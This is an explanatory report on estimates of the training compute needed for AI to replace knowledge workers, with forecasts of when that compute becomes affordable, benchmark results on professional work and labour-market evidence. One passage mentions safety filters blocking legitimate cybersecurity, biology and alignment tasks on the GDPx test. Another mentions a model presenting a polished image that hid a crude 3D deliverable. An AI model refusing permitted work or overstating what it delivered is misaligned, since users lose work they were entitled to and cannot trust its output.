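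An advantage of the Direct Approach is that experiments could narrow its range of estimates. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. Comparing their speed with an ideal judge's would replace the guessed slowdown factor with a measured one. Researchers could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare its estimates with the compute that game programs needed. Barnett and Besiroglu had done neither when they published.

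### What Davidson's model and GATE assume

Economic models of automation also need an estimate of the compute required for full automation, and two of the best known took theirs largely from Cotra. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson uses a median of 10³⁶ FLOP to train AGI with 2020 methods. AGI in his model can do all the cognitive tasks in the economy. As Open Philanthropy explains, he assumes that developers will reach AGI by improving and enlarging current systems, without a new kind of algorithm. He mainly studies how long AI would take to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, and he notes that a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP would make this transition much faster.

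Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI investment and economic growth affect each other. Its default requirement for automating every task is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP (about 3 × 10³⁶), with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The document describes the default as a rough central estimate from Cotra, although it is about a hundred times higher than the midpoint of her weights. Davidson's figure, Cotra's report and *GATE* are therefore not three separate pieces of evidence for a requirement near 10³⁶ FLOP.

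GATE is also useful because it models the replacement of workers as a gradual process rather than a single point on the scale. Under its default settings, computers can already do 10% of tasks. That share starts to rise once the largest training run reaches about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute, and each further order of magnitude adds about 15 percentage points until AI can do every task. "Replacing knowledge workers" could therefore refer to any point along six orders of magnitude, depending on how much of the work has to be automated. The starting point and the slope are both guesses, and the document describes the evidence for them as weak.

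In GATE, inference compute can also replace some training compute, with each tenfold cut in training requiring a hundredfold increase in inference. At the default limit, extra inference can shrink the training run by a factor of about 300, to 10³⁴ FLOP of effective compute. Better methods can reduce the physical compute needed by at most a further factor of 10,000 from 2025 onwards. Together, these reductions can lower the physical training run needed for full automation to around 10³⁰ FLOP. GATE's headline figure of 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP and a forecast of 10³⁰ physical FLOP could therefore describe the same system.

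### Sevilla's range and how to update it

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave a much simpler estimate in his interview with Filan. He thought 10²⁶ FLOP was probably too little for an AI that could work alongside people as a colleague, since the largest models of 2024 had already been trained with nearly that much. 10⁴⁰ seemed too much, because that is about enough to rerun evolution (he remembered Cotra's figure as 10⁴⁰) and engineers could surely do better. He concluded that his distribution was probably "pretty uniform between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ or so", with equal probability for each order of magnitude.

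Sevilla warned against taking such numbers very seriously. In his view, researchers know roughly that larger models are more capable and more general, but don't understand well which abilities appear at which scale. A uniform distribution over ten orders of magnitude is a fair way to express that uncertainty, and makes the effect of new evidence easy to calculate.

On Sevilla's original distribution, the chance that a run of 10²⁹ FLOP is enough is three orders of magnitude out of ten, or 30%. Grok 4 has since used 5 × 10²⁶ without replacing knowledge workers. If nothing below that level is enough, the remaining range runs from 26.7 to 36 on the logarithmic scale, and the chance becomes

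(29 − 26.7) ÷ (36 − 26.7) = 2.3 ÷ 9.3 = 25%

A failure at the largest known scale lowers the estimate by only five percentage points, because it rules out less than one of the ten orders of magnitude.

This calculation counts raw compute and assumes that methods stay fixed. If Sevilla's range instead describes the methods of 2024, and methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would be equivalent to 7 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2024 terms, and Grok 4 would count as 1.5 × 10²⁷. The chance that the 2030 run is enough would then rise to 53%. The forecast depends far more on whether methods keep improving than on Grok 4 having fallen short.

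### Whether brains are a useful guide

Yudkowsky rejects biological estimates altogether. He argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. As an analogy, he points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI became possible when computers could draw 20 watts. He expects developers to reach human-level AI by some undiscovered method, whose compute requirements cannot be estimated from today's methods.

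Some of Cotra's own evidence supports him. If her figures for evolution are right, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than all the world's animals performed in one second. AlphaStar played StarCraft at a professional level, though by that measure it should have been no more capable than the first tiny creatures with neurons. Cotra uses the comparison to argue that the evolution anchor is probably too high, but it also shows that equal amounts of computation can produce very different abilities.

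Defenders of the report reply that it sets an upper bound and does not predict how developers will build the system. If current methods would succeed with a certain amount of compute, AI should arrive by the time that much is affordable, and sooner if someone finds a better way. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in his essay. He argues that if better methods are likely to appear first, the estimate is predictably too high, and its midpoint is a poor forecast of when AI will arrive. He expected AI earlier than Cotra did. This is a strong objection to her dates, but it leaves the upper bound largely intact.

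Cotra's neural-network estimates rely only partly on the brain. They use it to set the size of the model, but take the amount of training data from machine-learning experiments. They can also be wrong because the horizon is wrong, which has little to do with biology. The Direct Approach uses no biological figures, yet with the original scaling law its range overlaps most of hers. This overlap is weak support because both ranges are very wide.

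Predictions based on brains have a mixed record. Moravec's date of around 2010 was wrong. But Sevilla recalls a forecast from about twenty years earlier, possibly by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that computers would match the brain in the 2020s and produce AI able to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse like a person. Sevilla considers this forecast a striking success because chatbots can now essentially do that. However, a system that can hold a conversation can't necessarily do an office job.

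In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra's report with recognising early that larger models would keep improving. He thinks events have supported its assumptions in most cases where critics challenged them, but he no longer finds its central date, in the 2050s, plausible.

### From requirements to dates

Estimating when a compute requirement will be met takes a forecast of how much compute developers will be able to use. In 2024 Epoch AI examined four limits on the size of training runs in 2030, with central estimates of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for electricity, 9 × 10²⁹ for chips, 2 × 10³⁰ for data and 3 × 10³¹ for latency. Latency, the delay as signals pass through a model and between chips, limits how much work a training run can complete in a fixed time, even with unlimited hardware. Because electricity gives the lowest limit, Epoch AI concluded that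 runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030.

Sevilla gave similar figures in the interview. He expected compute to keep growing fourfold a year until about the end of the decade and to reach roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. One year's production of Nvidia's H100 chips could have supplied about 10²⁸ FLOP for a single run. The main obstacle to making more chips was the equipment that joins processors to their memory.

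The supply of text limits training compute to around the same level. Sevilla estimated that the public web contains about 400 trillion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Adding images and video might triple the data, which would allow about ten times as much compute. Models can also generate training text for later models. Sevilla estimated that OpenAI's models were already producing about 40 trillion tokens a year, but training on such output sometimes makes models worse. He expected companies to overcome the shortage because they would have a strong incentive to do so.

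This limit affects the Direct Approach in particular. With the original constants, a model that can pass for a scientist over 5,600 tokens needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens of training text, or 100 times what Sevilla thought the web contained. With the corrected constants, it needs about one and a half times as much text as the web contains, an amount developers might come close to collecting.

Publicly known training runs are behind schedule for reaching 10²⁹ FLOP. If Grok 4 is still the largest of them in late 2026, growth of four to five times a year would have to resume immediately to reach that level in 2030. If companies have done larger runs without disclosing them, there is more time.

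Growth in training compute will have to slow at some point because most of it comes from higher spending. Sevilla said that chips were delivering about 35% more computation per dollar each year, which accounts for only about a fifth of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Longer training runs and less precise arithmetic also contributed a little.

By Epoch AI's figures, cost soon limits the size of training runs. A dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, so a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would have cost $250 billion. If FLOP per dollar grows by 35% a year, the same run would cost about $30 billion in 2030, and a run of 10³¹ FLOP would cost about $3 trillion. In its model of when transformative AI might arrive, Epoch AI caps spending on a single training run at between 0.014% and 1.5% of world output, which was $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023.

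Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year, and chips improve by 35% a year, training compute grows by a factor of 1.39 a year. A tenfold increase, which now takes about 20 months, would then take seven years. The table below assumes the largest run reaches 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and growth slows to this rate immediately afterwards. The last column assumes methods have improved threefold a year since 2020 and will continue at that rate.

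| Requirement (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Year reached with fixed methods | Year reached with improving methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | Sevilla's forecast for the largest run | 2030 | 2025 |
| 10³¹ | Cotra, short horizon | 2044 | 2027 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | Cotra, medium horizon | 2068 | 2031 |
| 10³⁶ | Davidson | 2079 | 2034 |

If methods stay fixed, a requirement 100 times larger than 10²⁹ FLOP delays the milestone by 14 years. A requirement just above what developers can afford in 2030 could therefore delay it by many years. If methods improve, all four dates fall within a decade of each other, even though the requirements differ by a factor of ten million.

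The truth probably lies between the two columns. Developers are unlikely to stop finding better methods, but they may not sustain a threefold gain every year. GATE's default ceiling of 10,000 would stop such gains in about 2033. Slower growth in compute would also leave researchers with less compute to test new ideas, and some past gains appeared only because training runs were getting larger.

Published forecasts vary for the same reasons. Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review of her report. Her median is about two decades later than the last column implies for a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴, which means she expected compute and methods to improve more slowly. Epoch AI's model, based on the Direct Approach, gave a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI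 cautioned that these figures followed from past trends and did not represent its authors' overall views.

The highest estimates run into physical limits. Sevilla suggested that using more than 10³⁶ FLOP a year might release enough heat to melt the Earth. GATE assumes more efficient chips and sets its limit at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which would use energy equal to 1% of what the Earth radiates into space. Even at that rate, a training run as large as Cotra's evolution anchor would take 500 years. If 2020 methods really require that much compute, more hardware won't be enough to reach the milestone without better methods.

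## Measurements of AI on real knowledge work

Forecasts of the compute needed to replace knowledge work differ partly because forecasters mean different things by "replace". It can mean doing a task, finishing a project, filling a job, or displacing most of the people who hold such jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a test task that helps separate these meanings, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards from the World Health Organization.

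| Meaning | What the system must do | Example from the account manager's work |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a task | Produce one piece of work from complete instructions | Prepare the quote |
| Finishing a project | Deliver everything a client ordered, at a standard the client would pay for | Produce a full tender with prices, drawings and a presentation |
| Filling a job | Handle whatever comes up for months without supervision | Find clients, win their business and keep it |
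| Displacing most workers | Leave employers needing far fewer people | Most manufacturers sell with a fraction of today's sales staff |

A system could prepare excellent quotes and still be unable to do the account manager's job. Before anyone asks for a quote, the manager must find the hospital, learn what it needs and work out who can approve the purchase. Afterwards, the manager must notice that the price list is out of date, or remember that a colleague promised the client delivery by March. The instructions for the quote include none of this because the person who wrote them had already done that work.

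AI can displace workers before it can do a whole job. If AI lets each account manager serve twice as many clients and sales stay the same, manufacturers need half as many account managers.

### Single tasks: GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on single tasks. The researchers, at OpenAI, chose 44 well-paid occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, all from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. People in these occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the researchers used 220 of them to compare models. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

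Another expert in the same occupation grades the results by ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. Each comparison takes over an hour. Every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgements per model. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok's output occasionally included its name.

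Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. Because ties count as successes, two equally good professionals who tied in 14% of comparisons would each win 43% and score 57%, well below GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

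The score shows which of two pieces of work an expert preferred, but both may have been flawed. Graders agreed only 71% of the time. Some of the models' failures were easy to fix without further training. GPT-5 had put stray black squares in over half of its PDF files, and Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated them by telling it to check its work. The new instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points.

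OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That gain does not measure how the model compares with a professional, so the 74% from February remains more useful.

A high score on single tasks can save a lot of time without removing the expert. Suppose an expert spends an hour checking the model's work and redoes the whole task whenever the work is not good enough. Then

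hours per task = 1 + 7 × (1 − success rate)

At a success rate of 47.6%, the average task takes 4.7 hours instead of seven. At 74%, it takes 2.8 hours, a saving of 60%. The expert still has to check every piece of work, because nobody knows beforehand which tasks the AI will get wrong.

### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems a harder test, using complete projects that freelancers had already done. The researchers, mainly at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, found most of the projects through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. They collected 550 and kept 240. The projects include animated advertisements, 3D product models, floor plans and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200, so a few large projects raise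 the averages.

An AI system receives the client's brief and files and has to return finished work. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports an agreement rate of 94.4% among evaluators.

The best system passed 2.5% of projects when the test appeared in October 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Scale Labs' autumn 2026 leaderboard with 21.25%. The project counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

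| System | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Manus (best at launch) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |

The top two models differ by only one project. With 240 projects, chance can move a score near 20% by about five points in either direction, so the order of the last three rows means little. The rise from 2.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

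Better testing conditions contributed to the rise. Brand and Burnham report that systems originally had one hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second AI agent also criticised each draft, which the first then revised. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% even with a longer time limit and more software, so most of the later gain probably came from better models and the critic.

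The odds of passing a project rose about tenfold in roughly a year, from one pass for every 39 failures to one for every 3.7. Another tenfold rise would take the automation rate to about 74%. This projection is rough, because the remaining projects may be harder than the ones already passed. They include transcribing music and testing a game in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly but current models cannot.

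A low automation rate also limits how much a client can save. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 on every project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If success does not depend on a project's price, the client saves an average of $100 a project in freelancer fees (15.8% of $633). The test capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project. A client who spent that much on every project would lose money, even before paying someone to check the results.

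### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Task length does not appear to explain the gap, although the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take people four times as long on average. When the Center for AI Safety grouped those projects by how long they had taken a professional, models' success rate stayed level or rose slightly with length. METR's time horizon, which relies on longer tasks being harder, therefore fits these projects poorly. A forecast of how much compute a one-month horizon needs may be of little use in predicting when AI will be able to do a month of design work.

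The kind of work explains more of the gap between the two benchmarks' results. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve images, sound, video or 3D models. This work requires operating graphical software and judging how the result looks, and current models are weak at both. The early successes on the Remote Labor Index included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval tasks, as well as logos and sound effects.

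The choice of tasks widens the gap between the two scores. Evaluators of the freelance projects view the work in a web browser, so the researchers left out back-end programming and other work that is hard to judge there. Models are good at programming, so including more of it would probably raise their scores on these projects. Neither test covers work that depends on conversation with a client or colleague. Including such work would probably lower both scores.

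The freelance test also requires a complete result, so a project can fail because of one bad part, just as a single mistake ruins the 20-step task. Scale Labs reports that 45.6% of failed projects had poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, with some failing in both ways. In one case, the design of a house changed between views.

Measured pass rates also depend on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models, and then applied it to two new ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 presented a convincing picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge had to open the model in the right software to discover this. The AI judge ranked the systems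 in nearly the right order, so it can track progress, but its scores were two to three times too high.

Results from two other tests of professional work conflict even more sharply. APEX-Agents, from the hiring company Mercor, consists of tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours each. An AI judge checks the answers against a list of required facts. The best score was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Mercor has revised the test since February, so the figures may not be comparable.

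The best model scored 12% on GDPx, a test SemiAnalysis released in November 2026 (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). The test covers 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. Models have up to eight hours per task and may have to find the relevant information among thousands of files. All the models scored zero in law, according to an article on a Turkish technology site (Tamindir, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, 2026). Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI do what people intend), but they do not explain the zeros in law.

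A developer could therefore report that its AI does three-quarters of professional tasks or about a tenth of them, depending on the test. A forecaster placing "professional work" on a compute scale has to name the test and the passing score, since AI may reach the milestone several years later on another test of the same profession.

### From projects to jobs

None of these tests measures whether a system can fill a job, because each one starts with a written request and ends with a single deliverable. Brand and Burnham argue that even a system with near-perfect scores would change how people do their jobs rather than fully automate those jobs. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Brand and Burnham compare this shift to the effect coding agents have had on software engineering. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse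 when they received less background on a task, as is usual in an office.

A system working without a supervisor also has to recognise when it lacks information. HiL-Bench, another Scale Labs test, measures whether models notice gaps in their instructions and ask useful questions. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with a score of 80, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65. An employee who guessed wrongly as often as these scores suggest would need regular supervision.

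Reliability is a related problem. In a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success on every question, that chance would be 91%. An analyst with that accuracy is useful to a manager who checks the answers, but a firm that acts on them unchecked will be wrong about one time in ten.

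The most direct evidence on jobs comes from Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and its standards may be higher than most employers'. But the work is mostly research, writing and data analysis on a computer, which should suit language models better than most jobs do.

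Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, reaches a similar view in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets a limited definition of AGI, which is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most jobs, where computer use is one task among many. In one trial, he told the model to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It compared 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. This was impressive project work, but it will take a year of trading to show whether the business meets his targets.

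### Evidence from the labour market

Freelance marketplaces should show displacement early, because a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Education, work history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the freelancer's hourly rate became a better one. This suggests AI can lower the value of expertise even where clients still hire people.

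Counts of advertised projects show larger falls. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites figures from the data firm Vollna for Upwork in 2025. Advertised projects fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%, so entry-level projects fell by about 13% relative to the market. Much of the overall fall may have causes other than AI, such as a weaker economy or clients moving to other sites.

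Upwork's management told investors that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less. Clients can now use a chatbot to translate a routine document or design a poster themselves. The freelancer loses that work, but no AI system has filled a job, because the client still gives the instructions and checks the result.

Upwork (2026), by contrast, reports that professional services in which experts use AI grew 72% in volume over a year, with earnings up 22%. It also estimates that freelancers rose from 28% to 38% of skilled knowledge workers in the United States. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if AI appears to create work. Their findings are compatible with the losses in small contracts. Among employers in general, most of the nearly 6,000 executives in a recent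 survey reported little measurable effect from AI, according to Nick Bloom, an economist who advises Upwork. These sources measure different groups, and none shows that AI has displaced most knowledge workers in any large occupation.

### How many workers the available chips could match

An AI system that could do any office job would displace people at scale only if there were enough chips to run it. A rough estimate of the chips needed starts with how much text a model produces while it works. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens on the 220 public GDPval tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026). At seven hours of human work per task, that is about 104,000 tokens for each hour of expert work.

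Anthropic does not publish the model's size, so assume 100 billion active parameters. Each token then takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and an hour of expert work takes 2.1 × 10¹⁶. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Assume it achieves 10% of that when it generates text, which is less than in training because the chip spends more time waiting for data from memory. In an hour it performs

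10¹⁵ × 10% × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is enough for about 17 hours of expert work. A million chips running all year could do 1.5 × 10¹¹ hours of this work, as much as 76 million people working 2,000 hours each. Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn $3 trillion in total, which would mean about 40 million people if their pay averaged $75,000.

A million chips is a plausible number for one large developer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that paid for H100s at an assumed $2 an hour, it would keep about 2.3 million of them running throughout the quarter. Training and experiments use part of that capacity, leaving perhaps a million chips to serve customers.

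The estimate could easily be far too high. An AI agent works in turns, and at each turn it may have to reprocess everything it has written. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per GDPval task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. If the text grows evenly, reprocessing it at each of 60 turns multiplies the work by about 30. Developers avoid much of this repeated work by saving intermediate results. A larger model also costs more per token.

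| Assumption | Full-time workers matched by a million H100s |
|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, no text processed twice | 76 million |
| All text processed again at each of 24 turns | 6 million |
| All text processed again at each of 60 turns | 2.5 million |
| A trillion active parameters, no text processed twice | 7.6 million |
| A trillion active parameters, all text processed again at each of 60 turns | 250,000 |

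The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 300. In the top row, one developer's chips could do the work of every person in GDPval's occupations. In the bottom row, those chips could do the work of less than 1% of them, and displacing most knowledge workers would take years of further chip production. All five rows assume the work is good enough to use, which was true only part of the time, even on GDPval.

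Visual work might need much more hardware. Some projects in the Remote Labor Index require a dedicated graphics chip for up to 24 hours of rendering. If every project used the full 24 hours, each chip would do only about 1.2 hours of freelance work per hour, and a million chips would match about 5 million people.

Training also uses chips that could otherwise run models. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training in 100 days, seven times Grok 4's total. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 100 times as much compute would have ten times as many parameters, so each hour of its work would require ten times as much compute. AI could therefore reach a milestone high on the training scale well before there are enough chips for it to displace workers en masse.

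### Compute estimates for the tested models

The tests show how far AI systems are from each kind of replacement, but they provide almost no points for a graph against training compute. Grok 4, one of the few tested models with a usable compute estimate, passed five of the 240 freelance projects (2.1%). GPT-5, trained with perhaps a fifth as much compute, passed four, a difference well within chance.

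Those two results indicate that, with the methods of 2025, a training run as large as Grok 4's (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) was not enough to automate most freelance projects under the original test conditions. They do not show how much compute would have been enough. Claude Opus 5.5 passed ten times as many projects as Grok 4, but Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from scale. Scale may account for much of it if Claude Opus 5.5 used ten times as much compute as Grok 4. If it used the same amount or less, the gain came from better methods, longer working time and the AI critic.
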